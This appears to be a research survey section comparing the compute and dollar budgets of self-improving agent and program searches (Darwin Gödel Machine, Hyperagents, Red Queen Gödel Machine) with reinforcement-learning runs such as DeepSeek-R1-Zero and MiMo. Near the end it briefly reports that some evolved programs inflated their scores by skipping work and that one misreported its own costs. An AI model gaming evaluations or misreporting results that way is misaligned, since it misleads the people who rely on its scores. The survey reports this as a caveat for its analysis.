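S is the number of test runs in which a member of the lineage solved its task, and F is the number in which a member failed. CMP stands for clade metaproductivity. In biology, a clade is an ancestor and all its descendants.

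Suppose agent A has solved 12 of 20 tasks and its children 12 of 60, while agent B has solved 8 of 20 and its children 33 of 60. A has the better score, 60% compared with 40%. But A's lineage (A and its children) has solved only 30% of its tasks and B's has solved 51%, so the search will usually produce its next agent from B. For each lineage, the search draws a random success rate from the range that its record makes plausible, then expands the lineage with the highest draw. A lineage with few tests has a wide range, so the search still expands it occasionally.

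The Huxley-Gödel Machine also tests agents in smaller units than the Darwin Gödel Machine, which commits to a batch of 50 tasks after its first check. Each step of the Huxley-Gödel Machine either creates one child or runs one existing agent on one task, so a weak agent may be tested on only a few tasks before the search moves on.

Some agents are tested on so few tasks that the highest average would often belong to a lucky one, so the search returns the agent with the best cautious estimate, such as the 5th percentile of its plausible success rates. By this measure, an agent that solved 9 of 10 tasks gets about 64%, below the roughly 73% for one that solved 80 of 100.

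Iacob and colleagues consider this search more sample-efficient than the Darwin Gödel Machine's, and they build their own system on it.

### Sharing lessons between branches

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each agent learns only from its own history. If two branches each discover a useful tool, no agent gets both unless one branch reinvents the other's. Weng and colleagues address this by picking two parents at a time and pooling each parent's past code changes, its attempt at a task it failed, and the outcome. Each parent then reads the whole pool and writes its own child.

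The parents are the two agents with the highest value of

α × √novelty

where α is again the share of tasks solved. Novelty measures how much the set of tasks an agent solves differs from the sets solved by its four most similar neighbours. Because of the square root, an agent needs four times the novelty to double its value, so performance counts for more.

Weng and colleagues avoided the cost problem in the earlier comparison by giving their method and their version of the Darwin Gödel Machine the same number of new agents, 60 on SWE-bench and 40 on Polyglot, and the same models at each stage. Each method cost about $13,000 on SWE-bench and $1,500 on Polyglot. Sharing raised the final score from 56.7% to 71.0% on SWE-bench and from 68.3% to 88.3% on Polyglot.

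The evolved code gives a plausible reason for the gain. Weng and colleagues list nine changes to the agents' tools that drove the improvement. The sharing method's best agent had eight of them, and the baseline's best agent had five. The baseline search also found the other four, but in branches that didn't lead to its best agent.

They also saved money by running the first two thirds of the search with Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, and the last third with Claude Sonnet 4.5. At their prices, testing 40 agents with Haiku and 20 with Sonnet costs $12,200, compared with $22,200 for testing all 60 with Sonnet. The search evidently still worked with the cheaper model, since the final agent did well with Sonnet.

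The switch to a stronger model makes the overall improvement harder to interpret. The starting score on SWE-bench was 20.0%, presumably with Haiku, so some of the 51-point rise must be due to the change of model. The 14-point lead over the baseline doesn't have this problem, because both methods switched at the same point.

### Editing the improvement procedure

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on coding and self-modification being much the same skill. This doesn't hold for an agent that reviews research papers, because getting better at reviewing doesn't make it better at rewriting its own code. The diagnosis in step 2 is also a hand-written procedure that the system can't change.

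*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes both restrictions by putting two agents in one editable program. The task agent attempts the tasks, and the meta agent rewrites the program, including its own code. Promptbreeder (2023) already rewrote the instructions it used to rewrite prompts, but a hyperagent can also change its tools, memory and the way it organizes its model calls. The model, tasks, evaluator and number of iterations stay fixed, as does the method for choosing parents in the main experiments.

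In one experiment, the system evolved for 100 iterations on two tasks at once: predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, and writing reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median test scores over five runs.

| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each job | 0.590 | 0.348 |
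| Hyperagents, with the meta agent kept fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

Hyperagents did not perform statistically significantly differently from the hand-adapted version, so their main achievement is doing about as well without being adapted by hand. The rise from zero in paper review overstates the improvement, because the starting agent scored zero for giving its answers in the wrong format, and always guessing the same verdict could get a fair share right.

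#### The token budget

A 100-iteration run used about 33 million tokens to modify agents and 50.6 million, or about 60% of the total, to evaluate them. Nearly all the evaluation tokens went to paper review, which used 500,000 per agent, compared with 6,000 for the robot task.

The balance between modifying agents and testing them would be quite different for other tasks. Modifying an agent took about 0.33 million tokens per iteration. Testing one on 60 Polyglot tasks takes 0.89 million, but having one grade 100 mathematical solutions takes only 0.11 million. In a search for a better grader, about three quarters of the tokens would therefore go on modifying agents. Evaluation uses most of the tokens when agents have to work through long tasks, as coding agents do, but not in every scaffold search.

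Token counts also omit the computing time used for scoring in the robot task. To score a reward function, the evaluator trains a simulated robot with it by reinforcement learning, which uses no language-model tokens.

#### Does it get better at improving?

Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents evolved on paper review and robot rewards and moved them to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad maths problems. They kept the meta agent fixed, let it write new task agents for 50 iterations and measured the gain in test accuracy. The median gain was zero with the original meta agent, 0.62 with an evolved meta agent, and 0.10 with the original meta agent and an evolved task agent.

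The evolved meta agents had learned things that were useful beyond their original tasks, such as keeping a record of how each version performed and notes on what had worked and why. But as in paper review, the starting grader scored zero because of its output format. An evolved meta agent could make much of that gain by fixing the format quickly, without being much better at anything harder.

A longer experiment suggests the advantage is mostly a head start. When the whole system could keep changing for 200 iterations, runs that started from evolved hyperagents reached a median of 0.640, compared with 0.610 for runs that started from scratch. The difference is not statistically significant.

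In a side experiment, the system could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which started as a random choice. Every run produced a bandit rule much like ProTeGi's, which adds a bonus for rarely tried options. The evolved rules had an average test score of 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the hand-written rule, but none of these differences is significant either.

Zhang and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". Progress in their experiments levelled off within a few hundred iterations, and they suggest that the fixed tasks and scores may be the reason. They also note that iterations can use different amounts of compute, because an evolved agent can make more model calls than its ancestors. A curve that steepened from one iteration to the next could therefore result from rising compute use alone.

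### Evolving the evaluator

The Red Queen Gödel Machine, which Iacob and colleagues built on the Huxley-Gödel search, also evolves some of its evaluators. In coding, for example, it evolves a code reviewer alongside the coder. The reviewer grades the coder's patches, which adds a signal to the benchmark's tests and takes fewer resources than running them.

Old and new scores would be impossible to compare if the evaluator kept changing, so the search runs in epochs, each with one fixed reviewer that grades every coder. During an epoch, the search also develops rival reviewers and checks them against patches that people have accepted or rejected. At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the current reviewer only if it does better on that check. After a replacement, the search deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer.

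Deleting scores means paying for some of them again. To limit this, the search re-scores old agents only when it needs them, and it makes each epoch longer than the last by a constant factor. If the boundaries come at evaluation counts that grow by a factor ρ, the number of re-scored results over B evaluations is at most

ρB / (ρ − 1)

With ρ = 2 and 1,000 evaluations, that is at most 2,000. Re-scoring everything after every evaluation would take about 500,000.

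Iacob and colleagues tested the system on DeepSWE, a recent coding benchmark, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Their baseline, HGM-H, combines hyperagents with the Huxley-Gödel search and keeps its evaluator fixed. Both searches ran the coder at low reasoning effort, which limits how much reasoning the model produces before it acts. The table shows the share of held-out tasks solved.

| Scaffold | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
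|---|---|---|---|
| Standard scaffold | 68.8% | 76.8% | 83.0% |
| HGM-H | 75.0% | 78.6% | 82.1% |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | 82.1% | 85.7% | 85.7% |

Scaffold search still helps a 2026 frontier model, but the benefit shrinks as the model reasons more on its own. The evolved scaffold adds about 13 points at low effort and 3 at high effort, where the baseline's scaffold is no better than the standard one. All the scores for evolved scaffolds are multiples of 1/28, which would fit a held-out set of 28 tasks or a small multiple of that. If the set has 28 tasks, the lead over HGM-H at low effort is two tasks.

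After using the same number of tokens, the Red Queen system and HGM-H had found coders of similar quality. The Red Queen system eventually found better ones only because it kept improving after HGM-H had stopped. On Polyglot, however, its search used 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens, and it solved 71.7% of held-out tasks, compared with 69.9% for HGM-H.

These searches can be small. Iacob and colleagues gave each run on the robot task 125 evaluations, enough to create and test about 21 agents. Each run used the equivalent of about 54 million input tokens, counting each output token as five. Instead of evolving the evaluator, they made the task harder each epoch by enlarging an obstacle in the robot's path. The average score was 0.365, compared with 0.306 when the task stayed the same. They report that this matches the hyperagents' result at about a quarter of the cost, but they also used a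 different model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, so the search method may not be the only reason.

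## Search budgets compared with reinforcement learning budgets

Some scaffold searches already cost more than some reinforcement-learning runs. The Darwin Gödel Machine's search on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 in 2025, while a research group can train a small model by reinforcement learning for less than $50. But the Chinese company Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for one model in 2026. The companies with the strongest models don't publish their budgets.

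### Small research runs

*Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) trains small models to summarize reasoning so that another model can continue from the summary. A run of 80 training steps took 8 to 18 GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) on H100s, a common data-centre chip. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, a run would cost $16 to $36.

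Larger models and longer tasks need more GPU time. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports 240 to 288 GPU-hours per run for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. *Glasseek* (2026) reports about 1,536 GPU-hours for a search agent with 9 billion parameters. The agent trained for 100 steps, each with 8 attempts at each of 16 questions. This makes 12,800 rollouts, at an average of about seven GPU-minutes per rollout.

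The way a run scores its rollouts can greatly change its cost. The research agent in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) cost about $1,700 to train. Calls to paid models made up $180 of that, and the rest went to 753 GPU-hours, which suggests a price of about $2 per hour. DR Tulu, a similar agent, cost more than $30,000. The paper attributes the saving to more detailed scoring, which let training finish in 140 steps instead of 1,900, with 6.8 times fewer rollouts. It also warns that GPU-hours aren't a pure measure of computation, because they depend on how quickly the search tool responds.

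Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with a GRPO run that used 24,000 rollouts, and they cite other research runs that used up to hundreds of thousands. In 2023, OPRO's full prompt search on GSM8K used about 419,000 rollouts, so measured by rollouts, prompt search had reached the scale of academic reinforcement learning before GRPO existed.

### DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a large run in unusual detail. The Chinese company DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, or 512 rollouts. The run lasted 10,400 steps and used about 5.3 million rollouts in total.

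The R1-Zero run used 512 H800 chips for 198 hours, or about 101,000 GPU-hours. Training the final R1 model took roughly another 80 hours on the same number of chips, or about 41,000 GPU-hours, and creating example answers for it took 5,000 more. At $2 per GPU-hour, R1-Zero cost about $203,000, and the whole project cost about $295,000 for 147,000 GPU-hours.

These figures leave out pre-training, when a model learns from a huge collection of text before any reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much compute as its pre-training.

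### The ScaleRL study

Khatri and colleagues wanted to predict how much a model would gain from more reinforcement learning. They used over 400,000 GPU-hours on GB200s, a newer and faster chip, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters to solve maths problems. They tested individual design choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, combined the best ones into a method called ScaleRL, and checked it in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. The largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, which is at most a quarter of the total and excludes the experiments used to develop the method.

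The number of rollouts in the largest run is unclear. The run had 7,400 steps, and Khatri and colleagues give its batch size as "2048 prompts". Their usual batch has 48 prompts with 16 attempts at each. If the larger batch also had 16 attempts per prompt, the run had about 242 million rollouts. If 2,048 is instead the total number of attempts per batch, the run had about 15 million.

The lower figure of 15 million rollouts seems more likely than 242 million. Khatri and colleagues describe their larger batches as 2.5 times the usual size, and 2,048 attempts is about 2.7 times the usual 768. The higher figure would also mean that the model went through its roughly 52,000 training problems nearly 300 times. The run's speed doesn't settle the question, because at the rate of their ordinary runs, 15 million rollouts would have taken about 30,000 GPU-hours and 242 million about 470,000.

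### Open models in 2026

Xiaomi's report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a much larger scale. The company spent $2.6 million on this stage for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which has 42 billion active parameters, and $0.9 million for MiMo-V2.6-Flash, which has 15 billion. The tasks include coding, general office work, visual tasks and cybersecurity. The Pro model's score on the coding benchmark DeepSWE rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during training.

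Each training step used 1,568 prompts with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 rollouts, slightly more than Agrawal and colleagues' entire GRPO run. Each rollout was roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens long, so one step used 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens. Generating the rollouts accounted for 43.8% of the Pro model's cost, training on them for 43.5%, and grading for the remaining 12.7%. The grading used agents to compare different solutions to the same task.

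The main text doesn't give the total number of steps, but we can make a rough guess from the cost. At $2 per GPU-hour, $2.6 million buys 1.3 million GPU-hours. If the chips were similar to H100s, that is enough for 90 to 900 steps, or 2 to 22 million rollouts, depending on how efficiently the chips ran.

#### The share of compute

Reinforcement learning seems to be taking a larger share of training compute, although the share varies widely. MiMo-V2.6-Pro was pre-trained on 30 trillion tokens, which takes 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP at 6 FLOP per parameter per token. If the chips ran at 40% of peak speed, pre-training would have taken about 5 million GPU-hours and cost about $10 million. Reinforcement learning would then have cost about a quarter as much as pre-training, compared with 3.75% for R1-Zero.

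Some 2026 models still use very little compute for reinforcement learning. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists about 53,000 GPU-hours for the stages that led to its released model. Reinforcement learning used 763 of them, or 1.4%. The list excludes discarded runs, retries and other experiments.

Researchers also disagree about how much of the total budget should go to reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found in experiments that the best share rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million, both tiny by current standards. In the mathematical model in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best share rises and then falls as the total budget grows, so the rise seen in small models may not continue.

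#### Frontier models

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have not published how many rollouts, GPU-hours or dollars they used for reinforcement learning on their strongest models. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute between OpenAI's o1 and o3, and a similar increase between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. The absolute amounts are still unknown, so the frontier runs could be far larger than Xiaomi's.

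### Converting budgets to FLOP

For a text-level search, the simplest conversion starts from tokens. A 100-iteration hyperagents run by Zhang and colleagues used 83.6 million tokens. The main models were closed, so their sizes are unknown. If they had an average of 100 billion active parameters, the run took

83.6 million × 2 × 100 billion ≈ 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP

The estimated compute is 5 × 10^18 with 30 billion parameters and 5 × 10^19 with 300 billion. This excludes the compute used to train simulated robots in the evaluator.

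For a training run, GPU-hours are often easier to find than tokens. The conversion then needs the chip's peak speed and its utilization, which is the share of that speed that goes into useful arithmetic. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) assumes 40% utilization for ordinary training and less for reinforcement learning, because chips are inefficient at generating text. An H800 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second. At 20% utilization, R1-Zero took

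101,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 990 trillion × 0.2 ≈ 7 × 10^22 FLOP

That is about 4,300 times the middle estimate for the hyperagents run. At 2% utilization, it would be 7 × 10^21 FLOP, or about 430 times that estimate.

A second estimate, based on tokens, suggests that the lower figure is closer to the truth. The maths and coding answers that DeepSeek later collected from a related model averaged 6,000 to 7,500 tokens. If R1-Zero's answers averaged 6,000, its 5.3 million rollouts had about 32 billion tokens. The model has 37 billion active parameters, and writing and then training on a token takes about 8 FLOP per parameter, so the run took about

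32 billion × 8 × 37 billion ≈ 9.5 × 10^21 FLOP

This implies a utilization of about 3%. That estimate is a little too low, since it omits attention and the reference model that GRPO uses to limit how far the weights drift. But 20% utilization would require answers to average about 45,000 tokens, and they were limited to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps.

ScaleRL's set-up helps explain why utilization can be so low. Its 80-chip runs used 64 chips to generate answers and 16 to train on them. Generation needs a quarter of the FLOP but took four fifths of the chips, so each training chip did about 12 times as much arithmetic as each generating chip. Chips can also sit idle while agents use tools. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that coding tasks add the overhead of setting up and running the environment, which GPU FLOP don't measure.

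Counting rollouts understates the difference in compute between a search and a training run that use the same model. Training takes 8 FLOP per parameter for each token, and search takes 2. GRPO used about 6 times as many rollouts as GEPA on average, so if the rollouts were equally long, it would have used about 24 times as much compute on them. The true ratio is probably smaller, because GEPA's prompts grow longer and it also uses compute for reflection.

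### The runs side by side

In the table, R marks reported figures and C marks calculated ones. Reinforcement learning has no candidates because it keeps changing one model instead of choosing between separate versions. For program searches, each candidate counts as one rollout.

| Year | Run | Candidates | Rollouts | Tokens | Dollars | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | **Text-level search** | | | | | |
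| 2023 | EvoPrompt, SST-5 | 90 (C) | 18,000 (C) | 5.4 million (R) | unknown | 8 × 10^16 (C) |
| 2023 | OPRO, GSM8K | 1,600 (C) | 419,000 (C) | 125 million (C) | unknown | 8 × 10^18 to 8 × 10^19 (C) |
| 2023 | FunSearch, admissible sets | 2 million (R) | 2 million (C) | 2 billion (C) | $800 to $1,400 (R) | 6 × 10^19 (C) |
| 2025 | GEPA, average of six tasks | unknown | 3,936 (R) | unknown | unknown | unknown |
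| 2025 | Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench | 80 (R) | about 3,000 (C) | 5.5 billion (C) | $22,000 (R) | 3 × 10^20 to 3 × 10^21 (C) |
| 2026 | Hyperagents, two tasks | 100 (R) | up to 10,600 (C) | 83.6 million (R) | $300 (C) | 5 × 10^18 to 5 × 10^19 (C) |
| 2026 | Group-Evolving Agents, SWE-bench | 60 (R) | unknown | 3.3 billion (C) | $13,000 (R) | 2 × 10^20 to 2 × 10^21 (C) |
| 2026 | Forty program searches on one task | 8,000 (R) | 8,000 (C) | 194 million (R) | unknown | 1 × 10^19 to 1 × 10^20 (C) |
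| 2026 | AlphaEvolve at Klarna | nearly 6,000 (R) | nearly 6,000 (C) | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| | **Reinforcement learning** | | | | | |
| 2025 | GRPO baseline for GEPA, per task | none | 24,000 (R) | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | none | 5.3 million (C) | 32 billion (C) | $203,000 (C) | 7 × 10^21 to 7 × 10^22 (C) |
| 2025 | ScaleRL, largest run | none | 15 or 242 million (C) | unknown | at least $200,000 (C) | 2 × 10^22 to 2 × 10^23 (C) |
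| 2026 | *DEEPRUBRIC* | none | unknown | unknown | $1,700 (R) | 2 × 10^19 to 2 × 10^20 (C) |
| 2026 | *Glasseek* | none | 12,800 (C) | unknown | $3,100 (C) | 1 × 10^20 to 1 × 10^21 (C) |
| 2026 | MiMo-V2.6-Flash | none | 25,000 per step (R), total unknown | total unknown | $0.9 million (R) | 3 × 10^22 to 3 × 10^23 (C) |
| 2026 | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | none | 25,000 per step (R), total unknown | total unknown | $2.6 million (R) | 9 × 10^22 to 9 × 10^23 (C) |

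The calculated cells rest on these assumptions:

- Closed models have 30 to 300 billion active parameters.
- Reinforcement-learning runs have a utilization of 2% to 20%.
- Peak speeds are 312 trillion operations per second for an A100, 990 trillion for an H100 or H800, and 2,500 trillion for a GB200. The chips for *Glasseek* and MiMo are similar to H100s.
- A GPU-hour costs $2. GB200s probably cost more, so the ScaleRL figure is a minimum.
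- OPRO uses 300 tokens per rollout and FunSearch 1,000 tokens per candidate.
- The two SWE-bench searches paid $4 per million tokens, close to the average at the GPT-5.4 prices in the first section if there are ten input tokens for each output token.

The row for forty program searches comes from Oved and colleagues, who ran 40 searches of 200 candidates for each pairing of a task and a method. Those 40 searches used between 108 and 309 million tokens in total, with an average of 194 million. Each candidate took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens because the prompt contains the current program and part of the archive. A single search averaged about 5 million tokens, roughly as many as EvoPrompt used in 2023.

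The FLOP column covers only language models, so the true total could be much higher for searches with expensive evaluators.

### API dollars and GPU dollars

Researchers usually pay for text-level searches by the token, through an API, and for training runs by the chip-hour. An API price includes the provider's profit, the cost of its spare capacity and some research costs. It also reflects competition, so a provider may charge very different prices for two models that need similar amounts of compute. The rental price of a GPU is the same whether the chip is busy or idle.

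The hyperagents run, at 83.6 million tokens, shows how much API prices and GPU rental costs can differ. It would cost about $300 at $3.64 per million tokens, the average price for GPT-5.4 with ten input tokens for each output token, and about $60 at GLM-5's prices. If the model had 100 billion active parameters and ran on rented H100s at 20% utilization, the run would take about 23 GPU-hours and cost $47. At 2% utilization it would cost $470, more than through either API.

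A dollar of API spending can buy more or less compute than a dollar of GPU rental. Large providers can process many users' requests together and keep their chips busy, which a small group renting its own chips often can't do. Some training runs have both kinds of cost. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* used about 10,000 calls to an image model and another 10,000 to GPT-5.4 to prepare its data, and its GPU-hours don't include these calls.

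Neither kind of dollar usually includes the engineers' time or failed attempts. A fair comparison of two methods would have to include both.

### Is the gap shrinking?

#### Rollouts

The number of rollouts has not grown across published text-level searches. FunSearch tested about 2 million programs in 2023, while the agent searches of 2025 and 2026 used thousands of rollouts. GEPA was designed to use fewer rollouts than earlier prompt optimizers.

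Large reinforcement-learning runs have grown from 5.3 million rollouts for R1-Zero to at least 15 million for ScaleRL, which has widened the gap between the largest runs and the largest searches. FunSearch generated 2 million programs, within a factor of three of R1-Zero's rollout count, although a FunSearch program is far shorter than an R1-Zero answer. R1-Zero used about 1,800 times as many rollouts as the Darwin Gödel Machine.

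For a university group choosing between prompt search and a small reinforcement learning run, the numbers of rollouts are already similar. *Glasseek* used 12,800 rollouts for training in 2026, about as many as a moderate prompt search.

#### Dollars

The cost of text-level search rose from about $1,000 for a FunSearch run in 2023 to $22,000 for the Darwin Gödel Machine in 2025, because researchers began to evolve agents. The most expensive 2026 search with a known price, by Weng and colleagues, cost about $13,000.

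The price of a large published reinforcement-learning run rose from about $203,000 in 2025 to $2.6 million in 2026. Among the most expensive runs, the ratio of reinforcement-learning cost to search cost has also grown. R1-Zero cost about 9 times as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine, while MiMo-V2.6-Pro's reinforcement learning cost 200 times as much as Weng and colleagues' search.

However, the costs of the two methods overlap at the low end. Both scaffold searches on SWE-bench cost more than the training runs in *DEEPRUBRIC* and *Glasseek*. A group with $10,000 could afford either method, so it would have to choose based on something other than cost.

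#### FLOP

The language-model compute used in text-level searches has probably grown too. Estimates range from about 10^17 FLOP for EvoPrompt to between 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP for the scaffold searches on SWE-bench. A scaffold search may therefore use several thousand times as much compute as an early prompt search, despite running fewer rollouts.

Large training runs still use much more compute than searches. R1-Zero used between 2 and 200 times as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine, depending on the assumptions, and MiMo-V2.6-Pro used between about 50 and 5,000 times as much as Weng and colleagues' search. These ranges overlap, so they don't show by themselves that the gap has widened. If utilization, model size and prices were the same in both years, the gap has widened about 20-fold, but much of that calculation reuses the same dollar figures, so it adds little new evidence.

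The table has no large reinforcement-learning run from 2023, so it can't show whether the gap was larger or smaller then. The FLOP used by AlphaEvolve and by frontier training runs are also unknown, and either number could change the answer.

### Why the table can't give a growth rate

Any trend extrapolated from the table would depend almost entirely on which rows were chosen. The cost of text-level search rose about 20-fold in less than two years, from FunSearch to the Darwin Gödel Machine. Another 20-fold rise would have brought it to $440,000, but the next scaffold search in the table cost less than the Darwin Gödel Machine. For reinforcement learning, the cost rises 13-fold from R1-Zero to MiMo-V2.6-Pro but falls about 65-fold from R1-Zero to *Glasseek*.

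FunSearch looked for sets of numbers, while the Darwin Gödel Machine had to fix faults in real software. The 20-fold rise in cost between them mostly reflects this change of task, so it doesn't show that people became willing to spend more on the same problem.

The compute needed for reinforcement learning also depends on the model. In the ScaleRL study, a larger model from Meta's Llama 4 family surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's final performance using a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement-learning compute.

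Published runs are also not a random sample. University groups report small runs because they can't afford larger ones, and companies choose which large runs to disclose. Papers often describe the run that worked and leave out earlier failures. *MiMo-V2.6* gives its training cost partly because the report is about spending more on reinforcement learning.

A better measure would follow one organization that solved the same tasks with successive versions of its system and reported the whole budget each time. The increase from o1 to o3 comes closest, although the tasks and the absolute figures are missing. Text-level search has no comparable series. The table supports only the weaker conclusion that the largest published training runs cost far more than any published text-level search, with no sign that the difference is disappearing.

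### What could raise search budgets

#### Cheaper tokens and longer rollouts

The same money buys a larger search when token prices fall. At $4 per million tokens, the Darwin Gödel Machine's $22,000 buys 5.5 billion tokens. At GLM-5's prices, it buys about 30 billion tokens, close to the estimate for R1-Zero. The search would still use less compute per token than training, because it doesn't update the weights.

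Longer agent runs raise the token count without adding rollouts. EvoPrompt used about 300 tokens per rollout. With rollouts as long as MiMo's, 18,000 of them would take over 2 billion tokens. Prompt searches that ran easily on one chip in 2023 would need far more compute if applied unchanged to today's agents, which may be one reason newer methods use so few rollouts.

#### Commercial services

Google Cloud lets AlphaEvolve's users run up to 100,000 candidates. At 39,000 tokens each, the highest average that Oved and colleagues found, a full run would take 3.9 billion tokens. If the model has 100 billion active parameters, that is about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, or roughly a tenth of the lower estimate for R1-Zero. Few users are likely to run that many, since the default is 100 candidates, but Google has a reason to encourage larger searches because it sells candidates.

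If thousands of companies each optimize their own agents, total spending on text-level search could become very large even if each search stays small. About 430 hyperagents runs, at the middle estimate, would match the lower estimate for R1-Zero.

#### Optimization after deployment

A company could also keep searching after it deploys an agent, as new failures come in. Repeating a hyperagents run every week for a year would take about 9 × 10^20 FLOP. Whether this counts as one search or 52 is partly a matter of definition, but if each run starts from the previous archive, it makes more sense to treat them as one long search, just as a training run that is paused and resumed is still one run.

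### What holds them down

Evaluation is the main limit on most scaffold searches, since testing one coding agent can cost hundreds of dollars. Every rollout also costs money in reinforcement learning, but the model learns directly from each batch. A scaffold search uses many of its rollouts only to decide whether to keep a candidate.

Users of text-level search also have fewer tasks over which to recover its cost, because it usually produces a prompt, program or scaffold for one kind of work. Xiaomi's single training run improved its model at coding, office tasks, visual work and cybersecurity, and the company can spread the $2.6 million over everyone who uses the model. A business that wants a better prompt for its own customer service has to recover the whole cost from that one use. It may also need to repeat the search when a new model comes out, because a scaffold that helped the old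 model may do little for the new one. Since the gains usually shrink as a search goes on, many users will stop long before the budget becomes large.

The exceptions are tasks where a small improvement is worth a great deal, such as improving the code that trains Gemini. If AlphaEvolve spent 100 GPU-hours testing each of 5,000 candidates, the search would take five times as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero and cost about $1 million. Google hasn't said whether it has run a search that large. If text-level search reaches the scale of large reinforcement-learning runs, it could well do so by running expensive tests like these on only a few thousand candidates.

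## What a larger search budget buys

Search budgets will keep growing only if the extra candidates improve results enough to justify their cost. Early prompt searches such as OPRO made most of their gains quickly. Until recently, it was hard to tell whether extra candidates were worth their cost in program search, because papers usually gave the best of a few runs, or of an unstated number. Several groups have now published enough repeated runs to judge this for small tasks.

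### One run or forty

In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), who also compared search methods by tokens, measured how much extra runs help. They tested three program-search methods on five tasks, with GPT-5 mini writing the candidates. OpenEvolve uses islands and an archive, EvoX also evolves its rule for choosing parents, and AdaEvolve adapts its search as it goes. The researchers ran each method 40 times independently on every task, with 200 candidates per run.

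The tasks included circle packing, Cloudcast and transaction scheduling (ordering database transactions so that they finish sooner). PRISM is a scheduler for servers that run language models. The Heilbronn problem is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

The table shows how much the expected best score rises when the budget grows from one run to forty. The percentages are calculated from the published scores.

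| Task | EvoX | OpenEvolve | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudcast | 53% | 14% | 6% |
| Heilbronn | 19% | 16% | 15% |
| Transaction scheduling | 3% | – | – |
| Circle packing | 0.8% | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| PRISM | 0.01% | 0.06% | 1.9% |

A search budget forty times larger improves results a lot on Heilbronn and hardly at all on PRISM. The two blanks are cases where programs inflated their scores by skipping part of the work. EvoX's 53% on Cloudcast is also doubtful, because Oved and colleagues later found that a winning EvoX program had misreported its own costs on that task.

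The same percentage can also matter more on one task than on another. On circle packing, 0.8% of the sum of the radii is 0.022, about twelve times the margin by which AlphaEvolve beat the earlier record.

A larger budget can change which method looks best. On Heilbronn, AdaEvolve leads after one run and EvoX leads after forty. Most papers in this field rank methods using one to three runs, so some of their rankings would probably change with more runs.

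### Evolution against fresh samples

A larger budget could also be used for independent samples instead of more evolution. In their token study, Oved and colleagues compared the 600 evolutionary runs with 8,000 samples per task, which the model wrote without seeing earlier programs.

Each independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000 tokens, while each evolved candidate used 16,000 to 39,000, mostly because the prompts for evolved candidates include earlier programs and get longer as the run goes on. With 40 million tokens, OpenEvolve can produce about 1,700 candidates at its average of 23,000 tokens each, while sampling can produce 8,000 at 5,000 each.

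For each token budget, Oved and colleagues calculated the expected best score from splitting the tokens equally among several evolutionary runs, using whichever number of runs scored highest. This slightly favours evolution, because the best number of runs isn't known before a search. For sampling, they used as many programs as could be generated with the same number of tokens. The table gives evolution's score divided by sampling's, as a range over the three methods.

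| Task | Equal candidates, GPT-5 mini | Equal tokens, GPT-5 mini | Equal tokens, another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Cloudcast | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 | 1.53–1.59 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Circle packing | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 | 1.15–1.25 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
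| PRISM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.06–1.15 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

With GPT-5 mini and an equal number of tokens, evolution does better by 5% or less on 12 of the 15 task-method pairs. It does better by 23% to 28% on the other three, which all involve the Heilbronn problem.

In Oved and colleagues' comparison, counting tokens instead of candidates lowers the average ratio only from 1.09 to 1.07, because evolution was barely ahead on four of the five tasks in the first place. This supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that evolution's advantage is often an artifact of counting candidates. A difference can also matter even when the ratio is small. On circle packing, 4% is about 0.1 in the sum of the radii, which separates a record packing from a mediocre one.

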